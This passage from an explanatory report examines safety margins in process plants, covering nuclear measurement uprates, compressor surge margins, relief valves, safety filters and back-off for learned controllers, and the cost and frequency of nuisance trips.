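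Feed supply and demand can also limit output. If the supplier can't deliver more feed, or customers buy only what the reactor makes at 16 bar, extra pressure has no value in that period. Product specifications, such as the flash point of Big West's diesel, are another common limit.

Most of the gaps between operating pressures and trip settings across a site don't reduce output at any given moment. An owner who added them all up as lost output would greatly overestimate what looser protection could earn.

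### Nuclear reactors: recovering margin with a better meter

American nuclear reactors are a well-documented case of better measurement recovering margin with the protection still in place. Each reactor's licence limits its thermal power, the heat it produces. The owner must show the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that the emergency cooling could handle an accident that began at full power.

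Operators can't measure that power exactly. They calculate it from the flow of feedwater, the water that the plant turns into steam, and from the heat the water picks up, so a 1 per cent error in the flow causes an error of about 1 per cent in the power. To cover such errors, the regulations required owners to assume that the reactor had been running at 1.02 times its licensed power (quoted in Fidlow 2026, *LWR Fleet Uprate and Capacity Expansion Opportunities*, a study for Idaho National Laboratory).

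A rule change in June 2000 let owners assume an error of less than 2 per cent in these analyses, as the NRC's *Guidance on the Content of Measurement Uncertainty Recapture Power Uprate Applications* (2002) explains. An owner who installs a more precise flow meter can now apply to run at higher power. The accident analysis can keep the same starting power, because a smaller allowance for error makes up for the higher limit:

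new limit = old limit × 1.02 / (1 + new measurement error)

An error of 0.6 per cent allows an increase of 1.4 per cent, and an error of 0.3 per cent allows 1.7 per cent. Most of the increases in the NRC's *Approved Applications for Power Uprates* are between 1.4 and 1.7 per cent. The smallest, 0.4 per cent, was a second increase at a Texas reactor that had already gained 1 per cent.

At Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, the NRC raised the limit for each of two reactors from 3,951 to 4,016 megawatts of heat. Under the 1.02 rule, an analysis for the old limit would have started from 4,030 megawatts. The new limit is 14 megawatts below that, which leaves room for a measurement error of about 0.35 per cent.

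The emergency cooling and automatic shutdown systems remain in place after such an uprate. Owners may have to recalculate trip settings that depend on the rated power, but Fidlow reports that these projects need no significant equipment upgrades. The NRC reviews in detail only the parts of a plant whose existing analyses don't cover the higher power.

Fidlow counts 73 of these measurement uprates among the 172 power uprates the NRC has approved. Together the 73 added 3,456 megawatts of heat, or about 1,151 megawatts of electricity, roughly the output of one large reactor. Some of that capacity is gone because plants on the list, such as San Onofre and Pilgrim, have closed. In March 2026, the NRC's *Expected Applications for Power Uprates* listed ten more measurement uprates that owners planned to apply for by 2030.

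An uprate costs about $1,400 per kilowatt and takes two to three years. At that rate, an average uprate of 16 megawatts of electricity would cost about $22 million. Larger uprates cost more than $3,000 per kilowatt and take five to seven years.

The measurement uprates were 42 per cent of all approvals but supplied only 14 per cent of the added power. Most of the rest came from larger uprates. In a "stretch" uprate, the owner uses some of the margin between the plant's operating limit and the limit the reactor's designer analysed, partly by changing instrument settings. This typically adds 5 to 7 per cent. "Extended" uprates add up to 20 per cent and usually need major equipment such as new pumps and turbines. Better measurement added power at the lowest cost per kilowatt, but it could never add more than the 2 per cent that the rule had set aside for error.

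The recovered margin also depends on the meter's accuracy. In January 2004 the NRC approved raising the power limit at Fort Calhoun in Nebraska from 1,500 to 1,524 megawatts. Westinghouse, a reactor supplier, then told the owner that the ultrasonic flow meter might not be accurate enough. According to the NRC, the owner asked for the old limit back before it had used the new one, and the regulator restored it in May. If nobody had found the problem, the operators could have unknowingly run the reactor above the power covered by its accident analysis.

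Westinghouse now sells a method for estimating a reactor's power more accurately without installing a new meter. It uses statistics to compare readings from many existing instruments around the plant. These readings are related because water and heat that enter one part of the plant must come out somewhere, so the calculation can correct for a flow reading that is inconsistent with the others. A chemical plant could use the same principle to improve its estimates of flows and temperatures without changing its trips.

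### Compressors: paying to pump gas in a circle

Centrifugal compressors have a minimum flow. Below it, the machine can no longer maintain its outlet pressure, and gas rushes backwards through it. The pressure then drops, the flow recovers and the cycle repeats, often within seconds. This cycle is called surge, and it can wreck bearings and seals.

An anti-surge controller prevents surge by opening a recycle valve when the flow gets too low. The valve sends compressed gas back to the inlet, which keeps enough gas moving through the machine. The controller has to act before the flow falls to the surge point, because the valve takes time to open and the surge point shifts with the gas composition and the condition of the machine. The surge margin is the gap between the surge point and the flow at which the valve starts to open. It is commonly set at ten per cent of the flow at the surge point.

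The margin wastes energy when the compressor has to recompress recycled gas. Suppose the example plant's feed compressor surges when flow falls to 70 tonnes an hour. With a 10 per cent margin, the recycle valve starts to open at 77. On a normal day the reactor needs 100 tonnes an hour, so the valve stays shut and the margin wastes no energy.

When demand is low and the reactor needs only 70 tonnes an hour, the compressor still has to move 77. The extra 7 tonnes are about 9 per cent of its flow and take about the same share of its power. If the compressor draws 2 megawatts at that flow, it wastes about 180 kilowatts, which costs about $29,000 over 2,000 hours a year at $80 per megawatt-hour. An oversized compressor that ran this way all year would waste about $127,000.

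Halving the margin to 5 per cent would halve the waste. With a faster recycle valve or a more accurate flow measurement, a plant could do this without making surge more likely. A learned controller that kept the flow steadier might also help, but only while the compressor is recycling gas.

The anti-surge controller is usually software, so the surge margin is mostly due to software control rather than hardwired protection. A plant can add a hardwired trip that stops the compressor if surge still occurs. The trip wouldn't change the flow at which the recycle valve opens, so it wouldn't raise the energy bill in normal running.

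### Winning margin back without removing protection

The invented plant can raise its set point in several ways while its trip still acts in time and its relief valve still opens at or below the reactor's rating. The gains below assume that the allowances add linearly, as in the earlier table, and that no other limit binds.

| Change | New trip setting | New set point | Gain per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
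| Pilot-operated relief valve alone | 18.0 bar | 17.0 bar | None |
| Sensor error cut from 0.3 to 0.1 bar | 18.2 bar | 17.2 bar | $200,000 |
| Trip response cut from 8 to 4 seconds | 18.4 bar | 17.4 bar | $400,000 |
| Better sensor and faster trip | 18.6 bar | 17.6 bar | $600,000 |
| Reactor re-rated from 20 to 22 bar | 20.0 bar | 19.0 bar | $2,000,000 |

The pilot-operated valve has no benefit by itself because the trip still limits the set point to 17 bar, where a spring-loaded valve already seals tightly. It helps only when other improvements push the pressure towards 18 bar. For example, if the plant fits the better sensor and the faster trip, and a new controller halves the fluctuations, the margin below the trip shrinks to 0.5 bar and the set point could rise to 18.1 bar.

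A spring-loaded valve would then leak much of the time. To keep the pressure below 18 bar except for rare peaks, the operators would have to hold the set point at about 17.8 bar, two standard deviations lower. A pilot-operated valve would let them use the remaining 0.3 bar, worth $300,000 a year. Here the learned controller's gain depends on the relief valve, and the plant can secure it by fitting a different valve that protects the reactor at the same pressure.

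There are cheaper ways to stop the leakage. Some spring-loaded valves with a soft plastic or rubber seat stay tight up to 95 per cent of their set pressure, if the temperature and chemicals don't damage the seat. A rupture disc, a thin sheet fitted below the valve, seals completely until it bursts. But neither changes the pressure at which a spring-loaded valve closes again. According to Pentair, a pilot-operated valve that opens gradually has a blowdown of 3 to 4 per cent at worst, so in the invented plant it would close at 19.2 bar or above. Most pilot-operated valves also rely on soft seats. Early designs could stay open if dirt blocked the pilot, but newer ones cope better.

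Better sensors are worth less than the values in the table if the plant already combines its errors statistically. With the square-root method, cutting the sensor's error from 0.3 to 0.1 bar reduces the total allowance only from 0.68 to 0.62 bar, which is worth about $60,000 a year. The relief valve's tolerance of 0.6 bar accounts for most of that allowance, so a more consistent valve would help more than a more accurate sensor.

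A faster trip reduces the largest part of the margin, which statistical methods can't reduce. The shutdown valve is often the slowest part of the trip, so a stronger actuator can save more time than faster electronics. But closing a valve too quickly can send a pressure wave through a liquid-filled pipe, so the designers also have to check the pipework.

Re-rating the reactor gains by far the most output because it raises every limit together. Engineers recalculate what the vessel can bear from its actual wall thickness and condition, and some vessels are stronger than their original rating required. The new rating needs the same safety factors as the old one, so re-rating doesn't use up the reserve between rating and rupture. For the invented reactor, a water test at 30 per cent above the new rating would require 28.6 bar, so the original test at 26 bar would not be enough. The pipes, flanges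 and every other vessel exposed to the higher pressure must also qualify, and the weakest of them sets the new limit.

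## Does a fixed limit make a learned controller perform worse?

A low limit reduces a plant's output under any controller. Output could fall further with a learned controller if the limit disrupted its training, or if the software enforcing the limit kept overriding its actions. In theory, a controller that trains with the limit in place can do as well as any controller that respects it. In practice, the models behind the software are imperfect, so designers add caution to compensate. In simulated chemical and biological processes, this caution reduced the amount of product by between about 2 and 22 per cent.

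### Three ways for a controller to meet a limit

During training, a learned controller adjusts its actions to collect more reward, such as income from product. Suppose the invented plant is at 17.8 bar, and the controller can lower the pressure by 0.1 bar, hold it, or raise it by 0.1 or 0.3 bar. A rise of 0.3 bar would take the plant past the trip at 18. What the controller learns from trying it depends on how the designers have represented the limit:

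- With a penalty, the simulated pressure rises to 18.1 bar and the training program subtracts something from the reward. The controller learns whether the extra product is worth the penalty.
- With a safety filter, software checks the proposed action, predicts that it would lead to an unsafe state and changes it, here to a rise of 0.1 bar. The controller learns that asking for more than 0.1 bar gains nothing, but it has no reason to stop asking.
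- With a trip, the simulated plant shuts down and the reward stops. The controller learns to keep away from 18 bar, and it keeps further away the more reward a shutdown costs.

A penalty puts a price on crossing the limit, and the controller will pay that price if crossing earns more. An extra bar in the invented plant is worth about $114 an hour. Suppose the controller can choose the average pressure but can't reduce the fluctuations of 0.2 bar. The simulator checks the pressure once an hour and charges a fixed penalty if it is above 18 bar. The most profitable average then depends on the penalty:

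| Penalty per hour above 18 bar | Average pressure the controller learns | Hours a year above 18 bar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $100 | As high as the simulator allows | Nearly all |
| $1,000 | 17.52 bar | 73 |
| $10,000 | 17.36 bar | 6 |
| $100,000 | 17.23 bar | 0.5 |

The controller trained with the $1,000 penalty would look like a success in simulation, because it runs half a bar above the present set point and rarely exceeds the limit. In the real plant, it would trigger the trip after about five days on average. Its simulator penalized crossing 18 bar but never shut down, so the controller learned to accept occasional crossings. A simulator that checks the pressure only once an hour can also miss a ten-second peak that would trip the real plant.

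Many training methods guarantee only that a controller will respect a limit on average. *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization* (Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues, 2020) says that, very loosely, this means breaking the limit half the time. If the average pressure is exactly at the limit, ordinary fluctuations push the pressure above it about as often as below. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) calls such guarantees insufficient for most engineering systems.

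Putting the trip into the simulator removes the mismatch but can make training harder. An untrained controller acts more or less at random, so it may shut the simulated plant down repeatedly before it learns much. *Reinforcement Learning-based Control via Y-wise Affine Neural Networks* (Braniff and Tian, 2026) reports a related problem with a simulated system of four connected water tanks. Standard learning algorithms sometimes drove the tanks to infeasible operating points and failed to train, and one algorithm is missing from the results for that reason. The researchers' own controller never had this problem. It started training as an exact copy of a conventional predictive controller, so its first actions were already sensible.

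### A filter that costs nothing, in theory

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that safety filters don't have to reduce performance, despite their reputation for doing so.

The proof relies on the largest safe set, which contains every state from which some controller could avoid failure forever. A car one metre from a wall and moving too fast to stop is outside this set, even though it hasn't hit anything yet. An action is safe if it is certain to keep the system inside the set. A perfect filter replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and changes nothing else.

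The argument has four steps:

1. If the system starts inside the safe set, it stays there, because only safe actions get past the filter. This is true even early in training, when the controller acts at random.
2. The filter can be treated as part of the plant. The plant and filter together form an ordinary learning problem with fixed rules, so any algorithm that converges on such problems also converges on this one.
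3. The value of a state is the reward from the best action plus the value of the state that follows, with later rewards discounted. A perfect filter blocks only unsafe actions, so the best result over all proposals equals the best result over safe actions. The equation for the best value is therefore the same with the filter as for a controller that chooses only safe actions.
4. Because of the discounting, that equation has only one solution. The best long-run reward under the filter must therefore equal the best long-run reward that any safe controller could earn.

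Training never quite reaches the best possible controller, but the filter doesn't add to the shortfall. A controller that gets within 1 per cent of the best reward possible under the filter is also within 1 per cent of the best reward any safe controller could get.

The example at 17.8 bar shows why the third step works. The filter turns the controller's four possible proposals into a fall of 0.1 bar, no change, or a rise of 0.1 bar. These are the only safe moves, so the controller can still choose the best one.

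The theorem compares the filtered controller with the best safe controller, and both must respect the same limit. In the invented plant, the trip's position already causes a loss of up to $2 million a year. A perfect filter at 18 bar would not increase or reduce that loss.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car that had to reach a goal among pillars in one task and circle as fast as possible inside a square wall in the other. Their most reliable filter simulated each proposed action followed by an emergency manoeuvre, and allowed the action only if the car could then reach a safe stop within 100 steps. With this filter, the car never hit anything in five training runs on each task. Controllers trained with it performed as well as the unfiltered ones on the first task and clearly better on the second.

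One of the unfiltered controllers trained in a simulator that ended the run at every violation, which is close to how a trip works. It learned to avoid the walls and pillars only after hitting them many times.

### Where a real plant departs from the theorem

The theorem assumes that training starts inside the safe set, that rewards are bounded, that the plant's behaviour doesn't change over time, and that a perfect filter exists. A plant can usually meet the first two conditions, because it can start from a known safe state and its hourly earnings are limited.

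However, plant behaviour changes as catalysts age, heat exchangers foul and feeds vary, which is why the refinery team with the catalytic cracker had to retrain its model. Designers can partly solve this by giving the controller and the filter a measurement of the feed's composition or the catalyst's age, which makes the change part of the plant's state, but they can't do this for changes that nobody measures.

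A perfect filter is even harder to build, because engineers would have to know the exact boundary of the safe set. According to Oh and colleagues, the exact calculation doesn't scale beyond six continuous variables. Bloor and colleagues note that a distillation column may have hundreds. The simulated car had 40 or 72 sensor readings, depending on the task, so the researchers trained a neural network to approximate the boundary. A filter that relied on this approximation alone let some violations through.

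The filter with no violations worked because a stopped car is safe. A chemical reactor may have no safe resting state that is easy to reach, because the chemicals already inside can keep reacting after the feed valve closes.

The theorem also requires certainty, which a bell curve can't provide because it has no upper end. If the invented plant's fluctuations followed a bell curve, about one reading in 3.5 million would exceed 18 bar even at the present set point of 17. No set point would completely rule out a crossing, so the safe set would be empty. Engineers therefore have to assume a maximum disturbance, and the guarantee holds only if no real disturbance exceeds it.

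### Filters that interfere too much

Many practical filters use a control barrier function, which measures the distance to a limit and restricts how quickly the system may approach it. For a controller that acts in steps, a common rule is:

next distance ≥ (1 − a) × present distance

*a* is a number between 0 and 1. If *a* is 0.2, each step may cover at most a fifth of the remaining distance to the limit. Pressure in the invented plant, starting at 17 bar, could rise to at most 17.2 bar in the first step and 17.36 bar in the second, even if a faster rise were harmless. If *a* is 1, the pressure could go straight to the limit. A low value therefore blocks many safe actions, and the theorem no longer applies.

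Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers* that designers often set this restriction by hand, keep it fixed and add the filter to an already trained controller. The result is often overly conservative. The researchers propose training the controller and the restriction together.

A filter can also stop a controller from reaching its target. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) explain in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* that a controller which reliably reaches its target may, with a filter added, settle at the wrong point, cycle endlessly or drift away without bound. For example, a vehicle can get stuck behind an obstacle if the controller keeps steering towards a target on the far side and the filter keeps cancelling the movement. In their simulations, tuning the controller and filter together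 removed some of the points where the system could wrongly settle.

Small corrections can also add up to a large total. A standard filter makes the smallest change that keeps the next step safe, without accounting for later corrections. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with a filter that also estimates future corrections, using simulations of a small drone flying past two obstacles. In one typical flight, the standard filter did nothing at first, because the drone's initial command was still within the rules, and then had to make larger corrections near the obstacles. The look-ahead filter began to steer earlier.

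The researchers measured the total correction as the sum of the squared differences between the commands the controller gave and those the drone carried out. Over 100 starting points, the look-ahead filter cut the average total by 49.5 per cent, from 200.5 to 101.3. A filter that planned 15 steps ahead cut it to 83.8, but took about 25 milliseconds per decision instead of 3.3.

These results are compatible with the theorem, which applies to a controller that trains with the filter in place and can learn to steer early by itself. The drone's controller was fixed and took no account of the filter. The size of the filter's corrections also does not measure lost production. But a plant that adds a filter to a finished controller should expect some loss that training the two together might have avoided.

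### What happens when a filter rejects good actions

*Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (Clement, Farsang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a filter rejects a learned controller's proposals in simulations of a quadcopter, a chain of masses, a vehicle steering around obstacles and a robot arm reaching into a shelf. None of these is a process plant, but the learned controllers imitate the model predictive control that many plants use.

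In this design, a neural network proposes a plan for the next 10 or 20 moves. The filter uses a model to predict where the plan would lead, and compares it with a backup, which is the remainder of the last plan it selected plus one extra move. In the strict version of the test, the filter switches to the new plan only if it respects every limit and costs no more than the backup. (Cost here means distance from the target plus control effort.)

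The learned controllers broke a limit in 0.6 to 7.0 per cent of test runs without the filter and in none with it. However, the simulated systems behaved exactly as the filter's model predicted, so the test couldn't show what happens when the model is wrong. The mathematical guarantee doesn't cover noisy measurements either.

The strict test rejected most proposals on two of the systems. The filter applied only 35.7 per cent of proposals on the vehicle and 4.4 per cent on the robot arm. Near the target, the new plan and the backup both scored close to zero, so a tiny numerical difference was enough for a rejection. The researchers then allowed a new plan to score slightly worse than the backup, by a margin that shrinks as the system approaches its target. With this change, the filter applied 98.3 per cent of proposals on the vehicle and 97.1 per cent on the arm, and the filtered controllers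 still broke no limits.

The harm from a rejection depends on the quality of the backup. When the first plan came from a full optimization, the backup alone performed on average at most 1.6 per cent worse than full predictive control. On the robot arm, it did slightly better than the learned proposals. When the first plan was deliberately poor, the backup alone performed 11 to 71 per cent worse than full predictive control, and learned proposals cut that gap to between 0.1 and 5.3 per cent. By analogy, a plant with a good conventional controller to fall back on would lose little from an over-strict filter.

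### Back-off and what it costs

Back-off is an operating margin that designers set in software, not in the plant itself, to allow for model errors and random variation in the process. If the limit is 18 bar and the back-off is 0.3 bar, the controller trains as if the limit were 17.7 bar. The back-off should be large enough to keep the controller from breaking the limit too often, but any excess wastes output.

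Pan, Petsagkourakis and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization*, used simulation to set the size of the back-off. They ran a trained controller through many batches with randomly varied conditions and adjusted the back-off until the share of batches that broke a limit was close to a target. Their controller also learned to predict the worst violation that each action could cause later in the batch. The researchers compare this to driving towards a wall, where the driver has to brake long before reaching it.

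They tested the method on two simulated processes. In one, cyanobacteria produce a pigment used as a food colouring. Petsagkourakis and colleagues had already tested a similar method on this process. The other is a reactor that gives off heat and has to stay below 420 kelvin (147°C).

| Simulated process | Product without back-off | Product with back-off | Loss | Batches that broke a limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
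| Pigment (Pan and colleagues) | 0.169 | 0.166 | 1.8% | 82%, reduced to 1% |
| Pigment (Petsagkourakis and colleagues) | 0.167 | 0.163 | 2.4% | Almost half, reduced to none |
| Heat-producing reactor (Pan and colleagues) | 680 | 532 | 22% | 44%, reduced to 9% |

In the pigment process, respecting the limits reduced performance very little. The reactor's 22 per cent is harder to interpret because the figure of 680 includes batches that broke the temperature or volume limit. A plant that obeyed its limits could never have made that much, so in that respect the 22 per cent overstates the loss from caution.

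It is too low in another respect. Even with back-off, 9 per cent of the batches went above 420 kelvin, and a trip set at that temperature would have stopped them. A plant with such a trip would therefore need more back-off and would lose more product. The simulation also checked the temperature only once every 24 minutes, whereas a trip would react to any peak in between.

Some back-off is due to ignorance of how a process varies. A standard formula gives a back-off that works for any pattern of variation with a known standard deviation:

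back-off = √((1 − p) / p) × standard deviation

Here *p* is the acceptable chance of crossing the limit. For a chance of 1 per cent, the formula requires a margin of 9.95 standard deviations, or 2 bar in the invented plant. If the engineers knew that the pressure followed a bell curve, 2.33 standard deviations, or 0.47 bar, would be enough. The difference is worth about $1.5 million a year. *Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control* (2021) notes that the formula is known to keep controllers too far from their limits, and proposes multiplying the margin by a factor between 0 and 1.

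A plant can therefore reduce its back-off by collecting more data and improving its model, without changing any protective device.

### What a trip lacks, and what a filter lacks

None of these experiments tested a learned controller against a real hardwired trip, so the comparison between trips and filters has to rest on how each one works. The review *Recent Advances in Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Process Control* (Devarakonda, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes the formal connection between process safety and safe reinforcement learning as an important question that researchers have yet to take up.

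A hardwired trip can only stop the plant. A filter can reduce a rise of 0.3 bar to 0.1 bar, but the invented plant's trip closes the feed valve completely, even if the pressure would have peaked at 18.01 bar. A trip also responds only to the present pressure, so it can't make a small correction a minute earlier, and its limit stays the same even when conditions would make a higher one safe. A learned controller therefore has to keep some distance from the trip limit, whereas it could run right up to the boundary of a perfect filter.

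The trip's advantage is that it needs no model while it operates. Suppose a filter predicts that cutting the feed by 10 per cent will hold the pressure at 17.9 bar. If the cooling system has fouled since the engineers built the model, the pressure may keep climbing even though the filter's software works as designed. The trip will still close the feed valve at 18 bar. The designers used a model to choose that setting, but they allowed for the worst failure.

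A plant can use both devices. If the filter acts slightly below 18 bar, it can gently correct most approaches to the limit, and the trip is needed only when the filter fails. The designers can include both in the simulator so the controller learns how the filter will change its actions and what a shutdown costs.

The filter can't replace the trip, because an intruder who can reprogram the learned controller may also be able to switch off a filter on the same network or feed it a false model.

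## What do nuisance trips cost, and does running closer to a limit cause more trips?

Each trip in the invented plant causes lost product, a restart and sometimes repairs, at an assumed total cost of about $500,000. Some trips happen because part of the protective circuit breaks while the pressure is normal, and extra sensors can prevent most of these. Others happen because the pressure really reaches 18 bar. Extra sensors don't prevent those, and a small rise in the set point can make them much more frequent.

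### Trips from broken devices

Suppose a pressure sensor fails by reading too high once in ten years. Engineers write this failure rate as λ, so λ is 0.1 a year. With one sensor, the plant has 0.1 nuisance trips a year, which cost an average of $50,000 a year.

Many plants fit two sensors and let either one shut the plant down, so the trip still works if one sensor sticks at a low reading. But either sensor can also stop the plant by mistake, so the rate of nuisance trips doubles from λ for one sensor to 2λ for two. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, point out that this redundancy makes a system both safer and more prone to nuisance trips.

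With three sensors, engineers can require two to agree before the plant shuts down. Two sensors then have to fail at about the same time to cause a nuisance trip:

1. Any of the three sensors may fail first, which happens at a rate of 3λ.
2. The plant trips only if one of the other two fails before technicians have repaired the first. The chance of that is about 2λ × repair time.
3. Multiplying the two gives a nuisance trip rate of about 6λ² × repair time.

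A 24-hour repair is 0.0027 years, so the rate is about 0.00016 a year, or one nuisance trip in 6,000 years.

That figure is too good to be true because it assumes that the sensors fail independently. A frozen pipe, a shared power supply or one badly calibrated test gauge can affect all three at once. The usual correction treats a fraction β of failures as common-cause failures, which hit every sensor together. Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, gives the rate for two-of-three voting as:

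nuisance trips a year = 6(1 − β)²λ² × repair time + βλ

| Sensor arrangement | Nuisance trips a year | Average interval | Cost per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One sensor | 0.1 | 10 years | $50,000 |
| Either of two | 0.2 | 5 years | $100,000 |
| Two of three, independent failures | 0.00016 | 6,000 years | $82 |
| Two of three, 5% common-cause failures | 0.0051 | 190 years | $2,600 |

Common-cause failures account for about 97 per cent of the rate in the last row, so the result depends almost entirely on β, which is hard to know. Lundteigen and Rausand warn that the standard checklist for estimating β covers failures that disable protection and may not suit failures that cause false trips. They also compare published formulas, and one widely used method doubles the common-cause term for two-of-three voting. *Spurious activation analysis of safety-instrumented systems* (Jigar, Liu and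 Lundteigen, 2016) develops new formulas because of weaknesses in the existing ones. Even a twofold error would leave the cost at about $5,000 a year, a tenth of the cost with one sensor.

Two-of-three voting is slightly less safe than letting either of two sensors trip the plant. The measure is the probability of failure on demand, the chance that a protective device fails when needed. Suppose each sensor also fails once in 50 years in a way that hides high pressure, and technicians test it once a year. By Ye's formulas, a single sensor would miss 1 demand in 100. If 5 per cent of failures are common-cause, an either-of-two arrangement would miss about 1 in 1,600 and a two-of-three arrangement about 1 in 1,200.

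Voting between sensors does not reduce nuisance trips caused by the rest of the circuit. The total nuisance trip rate is the sum of the rates for the sensors, the logic and the shutdown valve. If the relay and valve in the invented plant cause one false closure in 50 years, their nuisance trips cost an average of $10,000 a year, four times as much as those from the voted sensors. Relay circuits usually shut the plant down when they lose power, so a brief power failure can also cause a trip. *Refinery Power Outages*, a paper presented to AIChE, counts more than 2,200 US refinery shutdowns between 2009 and 2013 and attributes at least one in five to power supply and electrical failures.

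Adding a hardwired circuit beside an existing programmable trip also creates an either-of-two arrangement. Marszal's analogue copy of a trip, with a single sensor like the one above, would add 0.1 nuisance trips a year, at a cost of $50,000 a year. Three analogue sensors with relay voting would remove most of that cost, but the owner would have to buy and install them.

A refinery owned by the Malaysian oil company Petronas started with many either-of-two arrangements, although a study had found that they stopped the plant too often. Control Global's *Safety excellence cuts costs, boosts profits at Petronas* describes how engineers later converted some of them to two-of-three voting. Where a new cable would have been too expensive, they could use a wireless sensor or share a sensor with the control system. Neither option suits hardwired protection, because wireless sensors depend on software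 and a faulty shared sensor can give both the controller and the trip a wrong reading.

Petronas also considered a temporary automatic override, which gives staff up to an hour to deal with a faulty sensor before the plant shuts down. The override is easy to program in a safety computer, but a relay circuit would need extra hardware to recognise the fault.

### What one trip costs

Published estimates run from under $10,000 a trip to more than $1 million a day. *Applying Process Safety Experiences and Lessons Learnt* (Ansari, Moonis and Sheikh, 2021) gives the low estimate, for a generic oil facility producing 5,000 barrels a day. A false reading from a level sensor stops the facility for three hours and delays 625 barrels, worth $37,500 at $60 a barrel. The owner can still sell that oil later, so the paper counts only 25 to 75 per cent of its value as a loss, or about $9,400 to $28,100 per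 trip.

They put the price of two-of-three voting at $8,000. If the sensor causes one false trip in ten years, the voting pays for itself within a ten-year life, even at the lowest estimate of what a trip costs. Their calculation leaves out maintenance, which could reverse the result at that lowest estimate.

Costs are much higher at a refinery. *Refinery Power Outages* estimates that a US refinery with an average-sized catalytic cracker loses $340,000 a day at a profit margin of $5 a barrel, and $1.7 million a day at $25. A five-day restart would cost $1.7 million to $8.5 million in lost production alone. Burns & McDonnell's *Avoiding the Dreaded Shutdown* puts the cost of an unnecessary shutdown at hundreds of thousands of dollars. The firm designs safety systems, so it has an interest in a high figure, but the refinery estimate makes its figure plausible.

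A plant may not know what its own trips cost. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Trip analysis*, which used about 250 trip reports from 1996 to 2001, found that the cost of each trip was hard to determine even when staff had recorded the trip correctly.

Kenexis, Marszal's consultancy, offers a rule of thumb that needs no trip-rate calculation. If an instrument's failure would shut the plant down and cost more than about $500,000, engineers add enough redundancy to keep the plant running after one false signal.

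This threshold seems high for a cheap sensor, given the arithmetic above. If a trip costs $500,000, two-of-three voting saves the invented plant about $47,000 a year, which would repay an $8,000 installation in two months. The threshold makes more sense if the extra sensor needs a new opening in the vessel or a long cable run. Cenosco's *SIS Spurious Trip Calculator* includes such costs by requiring a return on investment of more than 15 per cent after depreciation, testing and repairs.

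Kenexis also objects to setting a maximum nuisance trip rate for each protective function separately. A large site may have 200 such functions. If each one tripped once every ten years and every trip stopped the whole site, the site would shut down 20 times a year.

### Trips from real excursions

The number of trips from ordinary pressure fluctuations depends on how often the pressure rises through 18 bar. The engineer Stephen Rice worked out how to count such crossings in the 1940s, for electrical signals. Masoliver and Palassini (2023), in *Counting of level crossings for inertial random processes*, review his formula. For a variable that follows a bell curve in steady conditions, it gives:

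trips a year = upward crossings of the mean per year × exp(−margin² / 2σ²)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the pressure. The first factor measures how fast the pressure fluctuates, and the exponential gives the share of upward swings that reach the trip point.

Suppose a new controller has halved the standard deviation in the invented plant to 0.1 bar, and the pressure rises through its average ten times an hour, or 87,600 times a year. At a set point of 17.5 bar, the margin is 0.5 bar, or five standard deviations. The exponential is about 1 in 270,000, so the plant trips about once every three years. At 17.6 bar, the margin is four standard deviations, and the plant trips 29 times a year.

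| Set point | Trips a year | Cost of trips per year | Extra income compared with 17.4 bar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 17.4 bar | 0.0013 (one in 750 years) | $700 | – |
| 17.46 bar | 0.04 (one in 25 years) | $20,000 | $60,000 |
| 17.5 bar | 0.33 (one in 3 years) | $163,000 | $100,000 |
| 17.55 bar | 3.5 | $1.8 million | $150,000 |
| 17.6 bar | 29 | $14.7 million | $200,000 |

Raising the set point from 17.5 to 17.6 bar earns an extra $100,000 a year but adds about $14.5 million in trip costs. The most profitable set point is about 17.46 bar, slightly below 17.5, because any lower and the plant gives up more income than it saves in trips. Running 0.06 bar below the optimum costs about $40,000 a year, while running 0.09 bar above it costs more than $1.6 million.

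The speed of the pressure fluctuations affects the number of trips much less than their size does. If the new controller made the pressure cross its average twice as often, trips would double at every set point, but lowering the set point by 0.014 bar would offset the increase.

The share of time spent above a limit is a poor guide to the number of trips. With a margin of five standard deviations, the pressure is above 18 bar for a total of nine seconds a year. A typical excursion lasts about 28 seconds, so the plant has one excursion, and therefore one stop, every three years.

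A trip can be delayed to give the controller time to recover, if the process allows it. Gould's study of a British steam system, in PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), used a time-delayed trip with two set points. The delay gave the control system time to deal with less severe failures and avoided unnecessary shutdowns. The designers still had to show that the trip would protect the equipment without the controller. In the invented plant, a delay at 18 bar would be unsafe, because the worst failure leaves no spare time.

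### When the pressure doesn't follow a bell curve

The formula is accurate only if the estimate of rare, large swings is accurate. Suppose the standard deviation in the invented plant is 0.1 bar nearly all the time but doubles to 0.2 bar for about nine hours a year, perhaps when the feed changes. Those nine hours raise the standard deviation for the whole year by less than 0.2 per cent, which is too little to notice. But at 17.4 bar, they raise the trip rate from one in 750 years to about one a year. At 17.5 bar, they raise it from one in three years to about four a year.

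Masoliver and Palassini give a more general version of the formula that works for other distributions. It needs to know how often the pressure is close to the limit and how fast it is rising at those moments. If the typical speed is the same at every pressure, the exponential gives way to a simple ratio:

trips a year = upward crossings of the mean per year × (density at the limit / density at the mean)

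The density is the height of the pressure's distribution curve at a given point. Engineers can measure it near the average pressure within days, but they may have few or no readings near the limit.

Some disturbances are sudden jumps, such as when a pump stops. *Rice Formula for processes with jumps and applications* (2012) extends the method to a variable that both fluctuates smoothly and jumps at random. Jumps weaken the claim that a steadier controller lets a plant run closer to its limit without tripping more often. Before the new controller, the invented plant ran at 17 bar, and a jump of 0.6 bar took it to 17.6, which was usually too low to cause a trip. At 17.5 bar, the same jump takes it to 18.1 and usually trips it. Two such jumps a year could cost up to $1 million, twice the $500,000 the plant gained by raising its set point.

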